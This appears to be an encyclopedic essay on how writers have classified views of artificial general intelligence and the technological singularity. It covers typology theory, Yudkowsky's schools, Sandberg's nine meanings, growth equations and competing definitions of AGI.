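# Classifying positions on artificial general intelligence and the technological singularity

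## What is classified, and what makes a classification

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and therefore about how close AGI is. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level in nearly all domains. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested that it would exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

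The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technological or cognitive change transforms human history, though writers have used the term in several rival senses. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in his obituary of a friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about how ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he did not date the conversation or mention intelligent machines.

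The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called it an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which intelligent systems design more intelligent ones. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers adds that, since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also recommended building such a machine early, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival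 depends on doing so.

Since the late 1990s researchers have tried to bring order to the resulting dispute by sorting it into types.

### Words, people and arguments

Anyone who wants to sort this dispute has to decide what to sort. One option is the meanings of a word. Chalmers separates a loose sense of "singularity" (ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences) from a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). His core sense, which lies between these, is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite. A reader can use this list without holding any view about the future, because it helps in working out what a sentence means, not whether it is true.

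The items may also be people or their texts. The classification then sorts their positions, meaning their answers to disputed questions such as whether AGI is possible, when it will come and what will follow. People and texts need separate handling because people change their minds. In a 1996 article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. By the time Chalmers wrote, the article was labelled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate. The prediction still belongs in a classification of texts, but anyone classifying people has to drop it or attach a date.

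The items classified may also be arguments. Chalmers breaks one argument for human-level AI into three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and an emulated brain would amount to AI. Objections can then be grouped by the premise they deny. J. R. Lucas argued against the first premise, using Gödel's theorem to claim that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computer could ever emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block held that even a successful emulation might have no mind.

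A classification of arguments does not also classify the people who made them. Penrose denies that the brain works by an algorithm but, as Chalmers points out, allows that it is a mechanical system relying on certain quantum processes. This position does not rule out building a machine that uses the same processes. Classifying Penrose under "AGI is impossible" would therefore be a mistake, or at least would need further evidence.

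### Typology, taxonomy, ideal type, cluster

A typology is a classification whose author defines the types conceptually, usually by combining answers to a few questions. In *Putting Typologies to Work*, the political scientists Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012) define typologies more broadly as "organized systems of types", but they focus mainly on typologies that fit a table, with one question along the rows and another along the columns. A taxonomy, strictly speaking, starts from observed cases and often has levels, as when biologists group species into genera and genera into families.

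Authors don't always follow this distinction. The encyclopedia article *Typologies* nearly reverses it. There, typology is a branch of taxonomy, and the researcher derives the types inductively from the material. Many authors call any classification a "taxonomy", as Chalmers does in a footnote about Yudkowsky's list of the senses of "singularity". Whether a title uses "typology" or "taxonomy" is therefore poor evidence of how the author classified the material.

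An ideal type, a concept associated with the sociologist Max Weber, is a deliberately simplified pure case. Real cases do not have to fit it, and researchers compare them with it to study the differences. Perhaps nobody gives the gloomiest possible answer to every question about AGI, but a description of such a person could still be useful for comparison. According to *Typologies*, the danger is reification, where people forget that somebody invented the type and treat it as something found in the world. This leads to bad explanations. For example, "She opposes AGI research because she is a doomer" explains nothing if her opposition was the reason for calling her a doomer.

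A cluster is a group whose members resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else. To find clusters, a researcher collects many people's answers and runs a program that looks for groups in them, without anyone naming the groups beforehand. The political scientists Ahlquist and Breunig (2017) argue in *Model-based Clustering and Typologies in the Social Sciences* that scholars who work with typologies can benefit from such tools. Unlike a cluster, a type in a typology can have no members.

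### The usual tests

*Typologies* lists the standard requirements. Each member of the population must fall into exactly one type, so the types must exclude one another and together cover everything. The author must state the dimension along which the types differ, and that dimension must matter for the purpose of the research. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld made a more practical demand in *Some Remarks on the Typological Procedures in Social Research* (1937). A list of types of family discord is useful only if one can tell whether an actual case belongs to a certain type, which requires a rule of assignment.

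These tests are easy to fail. A list that divides writers on AGI into believers, sceptics, engineers and Californians puts a sceptical engineer in San Francisco under three headings, because it mixes opinion, occupation and place of residence. Respected typologies have had milder versions of this fault. The economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond to a declining organization as "exit, voice and loyalty", but a member can protest and then leave, or protest and stay, so voice overlaps with both of the others. Hirschman acknowledged this. Collier and colleagues repair the list by asking two questions, whether the member leaves and whether the member speaks up, which gives four types with no overlap. "Optimist" and "sceptic", as people use them about AGI, also overlap, because someone who thinks that AGI is a century away and will be wonderful is both.

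Fewer types are usually better, but they make a classification less accurate because the members of each type differ more from one another. How much difference is acceptable depends on what the classification is for. A historian of ideas and an official planning next year's research budget could reasonably want different groupings of the same people.

### Every feature, or most of them

A type is monothetic if each member must have every defining feature. Triangles are a monothetic type because a polygon must have three sides to be one. Members of a polythetic type need only have enough of the features on a list, and they may have no single feature in common. *Monothetic / polythetic classification* quotes an example from the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen, in which four individuals each have three of the properties A, B, C and D. If each lacks a different one, no property is common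 to all four, but any two individuals still share two.

A looser form of classification groups things by family resemblance. *Family resemblance and semantics* (2015) quotes the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, who adopted Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word refers to may be linked in this way. They described a set of items of the form AB, BC, CD, DE, in which neighbouring items share a feature but AB and DE share nothing.

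Camps in the AGI dispute tend to be polythetic, meaning that members hold many of a set of views but no single view is required. For example, a camp's typical member might expect AGI soon, explosive growth and a bad result, and want research halted. Most people would count someone who holds three of these views, which is convenient because people seldom hold all four. But then we can't infer from membership alone that someone holds any particular view, such as that research should be halted. If the rule were looser still, two members might share none of the camp's defining views.

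Sutcliffe objected in the 1990s that talk of polythetic classes removes the need for definition, since the members have no property in common. This seems too strong for the three-out-of-four kind, because "at least three of these four" is an exact rule that anyone can apply. The objection is stronger against the chain, where each new member needs to resemble only one existing member and the group can grow indefinitely. Clusters are also often polythetic. Open Measure's *Polythetic Class (Dictionary Entry)* gives a definition based on overall similarity, under which cases belong together if they are more like one another than like the cases in other classes.

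### Property space and its reduction

Lazarsfeld observed that a type is always a combination of attributes. Some attributes are yes-or-no, some only allow ranking (one mineral is softer than another), and some allow measurement. A researcher can turn a measurement into a ranking and a ranking into a yes or no, but can't reverse either step. If each attribute is treated as an axis, every object has a position, much as a town has a latitude and a longitude. Lazarsfeld called the set of all possible positions an attribute space. The sociologist Allen Barton, developing the idea in 1955, called it a property space. Three yes-or-no attributes give a space with eight positions.

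Reduction means putting different combinations into one class. Lazarsfeld, who credits the word to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, describes three ways of doing it:

- In a functional reduction, some combinations drop out because the attributes are related and those combinations never or hardly ever occur.
- In an arbitrary numerical reduction, the researcher gives each attribute a weight, adds up the points and treats equal totals as equivalent.
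- In a pragmatic reduction, the researcher merges combinations because the purpose at hand does not need the difference. Lazarsfeld thought this by far the most common in empirical social research.

The procedure also works in reverse. Lazarsfeld used the term substruction for working out a property space that could have produced an existing list of types. The main example is a study of family authority for which the psychologist Erich Fromm had proposed four types: complete authority, simple authority, lack of authority and rebellion. Lazarsfeld crossed three strengths of parental authority with three degrees of acceptance by the children, and found that Fromm's types filled seven of the nine cells. Both empty cells had weak parental authority. In one of them the children accept authority fully, so there might be children who long for an authority that nobody offers them, a possibility that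 Fromm's list did not include.

Lazarsfeld noted that Fromm did not derive the four types from the nine cells, and that a vaguely worded typology will usually fit more than one space. A substruction is therefore one reading of a typology, and a reader who disagrees with it can propose another.

### A worked example

Four yes-or-no questions can be asked about AGI: whether it is possible, whether it will come within 20 years, whether growth will then be explosive, and whether the result will be good. The answers can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways.

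Half of these combinations begin with "impossible". The other three questions are moot for someone who thinks AGI is impossible, so those eight combinations can be merged into one, which leaves 8 + 1 = 9. This is close to a functional reduction, but it involves a judgement, because a person could think AGI impossible and still hold that it would be a disaster if it existed. Merging them does no harm if the aim is to classify what people expect to happen.

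| Row | Possible? | Within 20 years? | Explosive growth? | Good result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | – | – | – |

Suppose an author then offers three names: utopians, doomsayers and sceptics. A natural substruction puts the utopians in row 1, the doomsayers in row 2, and everyone who thinks that AGI is far off or impossible, the sceptics, in rows 5 to 9. The typology fails the test of coverage because it has no name for rows 3 and 4, the people who expect AGI soon and expect it to spread at the pace of an ordinary technology. It also groups row 6 with those who think AGI is impossible, although someone in row 6 expects a disastrous intelligence explosion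 in, say, 30 years, and differs from the doomsayers only about the date.

Adding a fourth name, "gradualists", for rows 3 and 4 would put each of the nine rows in exactly one group. The gradualists would still include both people who expect a good result and people who expect a bad one, and whether that matters depends on the purpose of the classification. The questions don't determine this grouping or any other, since nine rows can be divided into three groups in 3,025 ways and into four groups in 7,770 ways.

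A score does no better. If each "yes" to the last three questions earns one point and the total is called enthusiasm, rows 2, 3 and 5 all get two points, so a person who expects imminent catastrophe ties with one who expects gradual improvement starting soon. Barton also worried that equal totals on indices of this kind can come from quite different patterns.

Some authors also leave a question undecided. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and argued that an explosion would follow human-level AI unless something such as a disaster or deliberate prevention stopped it. He did not say whether the result would be good or bad, listing an end to poverty among the possible benefits and an end to the human race among the dangers. His position falls somewhere between rows 5 and 6. Allowing "undecided" as a third answer to each of the last three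 questions would accommodate Chalmers, but it would increase the number of combinations from nine to 28 (27 + 1).

Another problem with the 20-year question is that it turns a date into a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off. Chalmers reports several early forecasts. In 1965, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, up to 35 years ahead. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, 12 to 37 years ahead. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, up to 25 years ahead. None of these is a plain "yes" to "within 20 years", so a strict coder could classify three of the best-known proponents of the singularity as sceptics. With a 40-year cut-off, all three forecasts would count as "yes".

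## The meanings of "technological singularity"

The forecasts by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil concern three different things, although people quote all three as forecasts of the singularity.

Vinge gave "singularity" its present use in a 1983 article. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes the passage, which describes a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". A black hole can stand for a place nobody can see into, a point of no return, or a quantity that becomes infinite, and later writers differed in which of these they meant.

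### Three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so people who expect as much change as they have already seen expect too little | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
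| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent being could know what a superhuman intelligence would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

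Yudkowsky's thesis is that the core claims all support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other.

The three core claims support one another. If technology is accelerating, smarter-than-human intelligence should arrive sooner, and once it exists it can speed up technology further and make the future stranger. But any of them could be true without the others. Technology could accelerate because the world has more engineers, even if nobody improves on human intelligence. The feedback loop could start after a century of slowing progress. A superhuman mind that was bad at designing minds would make the future strange without starting a feedback loop.

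Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict between the strong claims with someone who extrapolates Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This extrapolation contradicts the event-horizon school because it predicts what greater minds will achieve. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school because minds running at the speed of transistors would outpace Moore's law. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. Supporters of the intelligence explosion who expect intelligence to surge until it hits physical limits are predicting events in a period that is unpredictable under the strong event-horizon claim.

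All of these conflicts concern the time after the first smarter-than-human mind. A person can consistently use smooth curves to predict when that mind will arrive and expect a chain reaction afterward. The younger Yudkowsky did roughly this in a 1996 article. His prediction of a singularity by 2021 relied, as Chalmers notes, on extrapolating hardware trends, and the same article described AIs doubling their own speed at ever shorter intervals once they reached human level. So "tend to contradict" is about right, since "contradict" alone would be too strong.

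Yudkowsky also lists a dismissive fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", in which the singularity is some huge, unspecified event that crazy nerds are waiting for. This meaning has no testable thesis. Yudkowsky thinks a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky objects that nothing follows from this definition, so it gives no reason why that moment should matter.

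### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Yudkowsky names only Vinge as an advocate of the event horizon, and Vinge fits that position poorly. The problem had come up ten years earlier, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied, in the mailing-list message *Re: Black Goo* (1997), to a correspondent who defined the singularity, supposedly following Vinge, as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom pointed out that such a singularity is relative to the observer. It would not occur for someone who could make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power were exploding.

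In his contribution to *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Bostrom separated three things that the word might refer to: Verticality (extremely steep progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If progress turned vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict a good deal, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

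Bostrom doubted Unpredictability, the claim that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity. He thought that a superintelligence would probably colonize space in an expanding sphere, and that competing agents would behave to some extent as economics predicts. If its makers avoided serious mistakes, the superintelligence would share their values and have the power to shape the world accordingly. Bostrom also noted that anyone who accepted Unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could foresee the effect of trying.

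These examples also weaken the argument behind the strong claim. Yudkowsky illustrates that argument with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. But even a weak player can predict that Deep Blue will win.

Vinge seems to have agreed. The economist Robin Hanson reported in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) that Vinge had "mostly" satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that "qualitatively less understandable" was the refined version. Nine days later Hanson forwarded a statement, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), in which Vinge reduced the idea to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than earlier advances.

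Vinge's definition is a claim about superintelligence, combined with a weaker version of the event-horizon claim that we can't predict what follows. It doesn't specify how fast the change would happen. Vinge allowed for a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff or no recognizable singularity, and for several routes, including AI, the amplification of human intelligence, the Internet and biology. In what he called a foolish bet, he named a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems as the most likely outcome. The second most likely was that no singularity would occur because people would never learn to manage complex software.

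The 1993 essay that made the term popular, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), is broader. It predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) identifies three mechanisms in the essay: constant acceleration of technology, an eventual intelligence explosion and the human desire for competitive advantage. The essay therefore belongs in at least two schools, and the 1998 statement belongs in a mild version of one. By 1998 Vinge, the only listed advocate of the strong event-horizon claim, had apparently abandoned it. Yudkowsky's event-horizon school can still serve as an ideal type, but it does not accurately describe what Vinge thought.

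### Nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a longer list of nine meanings found in the literature.

| | Meaning | Proponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth of technology, with the economy and society changing too | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Gary Flake |
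| C | Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organization, such as posthumans succeeding humans | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
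| G | Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| H | Inflexion point: growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is where acceleration turns into deceleration | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| I | Infinite progress: the rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | few, if any; perhaps Frank Tipler |

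Sandberg thinks these meanings fall into three major groups: accelerating change, prediction horizon, and intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credits Bostrom with noticing them first, in his 1998 comments. The writer Damien Broderick reports in *comments on Vinge's Singularity* that Sandberg had distinguished three versions even earlier: a Transcension, in which people become something more than human and unknowable; an Inflexion Point; and a Wall or Prediction Horizon. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because invoking it ends inquiry, much as saying "It is the Will of God" does.

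The nine meanings are a list of uses and would not work as a typology, because they overlap. C is a case of B in which the improving technology is intelligence, I is an extreme form of A, and C would normally lead to D. Sandberg acknowledges the overlap and says that many writers combine the meanings. The list also includes the inflexion point, which Yudkowsky had rejected because it lacked an argument. D would fail the same test, because it rests on a one-line definition from the Singularity Institute, the organization that supported Yudkowsky's own work. Both can still be included, because a list of uses can record a meaning even if the people who use it have no argument.

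Under every meaning, a singularity may be local, when one system or small group takes off, or global, when the whole economy does. It may also be fast or slow, on timescales ranging from computational to historical. Sandberg adds that people disagree about whether the event, the process or the long trend matters most.

Sandberg then reviews mathematical models and historical estimates and tags them with the letters. Of the 18 tagged entries, 14 carry an A and none carries a C, even though Sandberg describes one of Vinge's arguments as a restatement of Good's intelligence explosion. The formal versions of that argument contain quantities such as "world knowledge" and computer speed, but they don't explain how a mind improves a mind. Sandberg complains of a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and adds that historical growth data probably can't support or refute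 one.

Researchers sometimes disagree even about which growth curve fits the same data. Modis collected turning points in evolution and history, estimated the jump in complexity at each, and found that an S-curve fitted best, with the present about halfway through the history of the universe (meaning H). Kurzweil re-plotted Modis's data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade (meaning A).

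### One equation, several claims

A simple growth equation makes some of the differences exact. In

X′(t) = gX(t)^φ

X is the level of knowledge or technology, X′ is how fast it is growing, g sets the scale, and the exponent φ sets how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. Here X starts at 1 and g is 0.05 per year, so growth begins at 5% a year whatever φ is. The last row of the table uses a slightly different law, in which a logarithm replaces the exponent.

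| Growth law | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| φ = 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| φ = 2 | 2.00 | 20.00 | infinite | – |
| X′ = gX(1 + log X) | 1.91 | 4.88 | 5.57 | 595 |

The solution is (1 + gt/2)² with φ = 0.5, the exponential e^(gt) with φ = 1, and 1/(1 − gt) with φ = 2. After ten years the exponential and the φ = 2 curve differ by about a fifth, which researchers could easily miss with a poor measure of "technology". At t = 20 the exponential has reached 2.72 and the φ = 2 curve has no finite value.

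Even "accelerating" is ambiguous. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added per year, from relative growth, the percentage added. With φ = 0.5, the yearly amount keeps rising while the percentage falls from 5% at the start to 2.5% after 40 years. With φ = 2, both rise, and the percentage reaches 100% a year by year 19. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. Two people can therefore agree that technology is accelerating but disagree about the important distinctions in the table.

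The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argue that only φ = 1 gives a plausible history of knowledge. A higher φ makes knowledge infinite at some future date, and a lower φ makes it zero at some past date (40 years before the start, in the φ = 0.5 row). Sandberg replies that nobody should expect an abstract model of a complex process to hold forever. It can fit well for a long time and then fail, and a predicted infinity may mark roughly when some neglected factor becomes dominant.

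*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a famous failure of this sort. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a φ = 2 curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, the population had left the curve by the 1970s.

The logarithmic row is the easiest to overlook. Its growth eventually outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that recent models of AI improving AI have missed this possibility because they raise capability to a power, and under a power law any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. For a general law A′ = f(A), the time to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. There is a mathematical singularity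 if the integral is finite, but for A log A it is infinite. Sandberg gave a similar example in 2010, before most of the models Ord criticizes appeared.

Ord also argues that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time, the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, this can't happen, however large each improvement is.

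In Chalmers's very strict sense, a "singularity" is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that human-level AIs take two years to design hardware that runs twice as fast. Once they run on that hardware, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many generations fit into that time. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the four years. In Solomonoff's own model, as Sandberg works it out, cutting spending on AI a hundredfold delays the point of infinite growth only from 4.62 years to 21.51.

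Chalmers accepts that physics rules out a singularity in the strict sense, so he prefers the core sense, Good's intelligence explosion. His three senses are roughly nested, since a singularity in the strict sense would also be one in the core sense and probably in the loose one, while Yudkowsky's schools are supposed to be rivals, at least in their strong forms. The loose sense also combines two ideas that Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart, accelerating change and the unpredictability of the event horizon.

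Kurzweil is hard to place in any of these schemes. Yudkowsky and Sandberg both class him under accelerating change, and Sandberg also assigns Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" to B. But in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify, because each user of a network gains only a little from additional users, so the value of a network with n users grows like n log n. He thought the data might support a double exponential, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed unlikely. This puts him in the logarithmic row, where growth is faster than an ordinary exponential but short of infinity. So although Kurzweil wrote *The Singularity is Near*, he doesn't predict a singularity on a strict definition.

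Kurzweil means more than growth by "singularity". Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained* (2026), gives Kurzweil's dates as about 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and about 2045 for a merging of human and machine intelligence. The merger is closer to meanings D and F.

### A common core?

Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, took the opposite approach from Sandberg. Eden ran the Sapience Project, a think tank, and had co-edited a volume of essays by supporters and critics of the idea. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the mid-21st century shares three features. The first is superintelligence, so far above human intelligence that IQ scores lose their meaning. The second is acceleration in some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power or economic output. The third is a discontinuity, a turning point in human history that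 could last a few hours or some decades.

Of Sandberg's nine meanings, only C, the intelligence explosion, clearly has all three. A and G do not require superintelligence, as a model of cities by West and colleagues shows. In the model, larger cities innovate more per head, so growth heads towards infinity and then collapse unless new innovations arrive ever faster. In his history of the world economy, Hanson finds eras of hunting, farming and industry in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. Sandberg counts the jumps between these eras as past singularities in sense F. In the physicist D. J. LePoire's curves for progress in physics, the inflexion point (sense H) falls in 1925.

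Eden can answer most of these, since the claim covers only singularities expected by the middle of this century. But this answer does not address what Sandberg calls a linear takeover. In that scenario, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. Observers notice little until the line crosses the narrow human range, after which machines permanently surpass humans. The scenario includes superintelligence and a turning point but no acceleration. Vinge's two-point statement doesn't mention acceleration either, and Vinge is unlikely to have used the term carelessly.

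Eden's definition also risks circularity. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the transition would be especially important on a cosmic scale. Eden could have treated this as a singularity without discontinuity and dropped that third feature from the definition. Instead he presents Chaisson as an opponent of singularity hypotheses. If every account that lacks a feature is classed as opposition or as careless, none can count as a counterexample to the definition.

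An earlier definition by Eden and colleagues did not mention superintelligence because they thought it was implied. Thorstad uses this version, which consists of a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. The definition does not specify the quantity, so a theory of cities could supply one. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of self-improving machines and then rejects the resulting hypothesis, chiefly because of its growth assumptions. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, the same growth takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

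After finding a common core, Eden distinguishes two singularity scenarios, one in which AI becomes superintelligent and one in which people do, by merging with their technology. He attributes much of the confusion in the debate to mixing these up, and the distinction is useful. But he also describes the AI scenario as often dystopian and the human one as usually utopian, and concludes that the word stands either for one of the greatest threats to humanity or for its most magnificent transcendence. This conflates who becomes superintelligent with whether the outcome is desirable. Good's docile ultraintelligent machine is an AI scenario with a desirable outcome, and enhanced humans could treat everyone else very badly. Some authors also don't commit to one route. Yudkowsky illustrates the intelligence explosion with people who use brain-computer interfaces to design better ones, and Vinge lists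 both routes.

### Sortings since 2025

Recent work tends to distinguish types of explosion rather than meanings of the word "singularity". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion separately. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the intelligence explosion by its feedback loops, according to whether AI improves only AI software, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip production. Ord draws a separate distinction between an intelligence explosion and an efficiency explosion, in which the amount of AI labour per chip grows. Several recent models describe an efficiency explosion, because the quantity that grows in them is computational efficiency. There is still no real model of an intelligence explosion, a gap that Sandberg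 found in 2010.

Others have kept the word and added to its meanings. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats definitions that stress technology and its effect on human biology as similar in spirit, and separates them from economic and sociological ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an economic definition, a state in which the economy and civilization no longer need human input. This fits none of the nine meanings exactly, because it is a lasting condition that could in principle come about slowly and without superintelligence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines a "social singularity" as a break that occurs when society acts as if the technological singularity were already under way or inevitable. People might then restrict AI and prevent the event they expected, so a social singularity could happen without a technological one.

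*Technological Singularity* (Harillo Pla, 2026) sorts possible outcomes, using twelve scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark. It arranges them in six pairs of opposites and proposes a middle term for each pair. For example, an AI that gives spiritual guidance could fall between one that protects people like a god and one that people keep enslaved. The paper defines the singularity as AI becoming uncontrollable, but some of the scenarios do not fit this definition. The enslaved AI is under control, and in two other scenarios no singularity occurs because humanity either destroys itself first or gives up the technology.

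AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, says that alignment researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much because people have used it so inconsistently, but executives have taken it up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity in May 2026. In July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AGI had in effect already arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026) reports that he has since dismissed talk of the singularity as made up, which is consistent with his earlier statement if the two terms mean different things.

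Whether Altman was right depends on the definition of the singularity, and commentators used several. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that standard Altman has a good case, since AI already does part of the work of building its successors. Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), disagreed with Altman, using the far more demanding standard of Good's ultraintelligent machine. DT Next's *AI hype* (2026) also disagreed, and credited Vinge with a "precise meaning" that combines superhuman intelligence, self-improvement, acceleration and the loss of both prediction and control.

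Altman had already said in 2025 that we were "past the event horizon". This version is harder to check. The Week quotes Bostrom's observation that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing anything. Axios reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", which, taken literally, is the φ = 1 row of the table.

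## The definitions of artificial general intelligence

All four questions used earlier to sort positions are about AGI, so we can't compare two people's answers until we know what each of them means by the term. A classification that skips this step will partly sort people by how they define AGI.

The term was coined twice, first by the physicist Mark Gubrud in a 1997 paper on technology and its risks, and again in 2002 by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and suggested it to two colleagues who needed a book title. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") reports that Legg and his colleagues wanted a new name because "AI" had come to include spam filters, and that they learned of Gubrud's paper only around 2005. It also lists four incompatible definitions in use today. OpenAI defines the term by economic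 value, the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by the acceleration of research.

### What is supposed to resemble the mind

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, start from a broad description of AI as the attempt to make a computer work like a human mind. A computer can't resemble a mind in every respect, so researchers have to choose which respect matters. The paper distinguishes three senses of "AI":

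- AI-1 behaves exactly like a human mind. The best-known example is a machine that passes the Turing test by conversing as a person would.
- AI-2 solves certain problems that only human minds could solve before.
- AI-3 has the same cognitive functions as a human mind.

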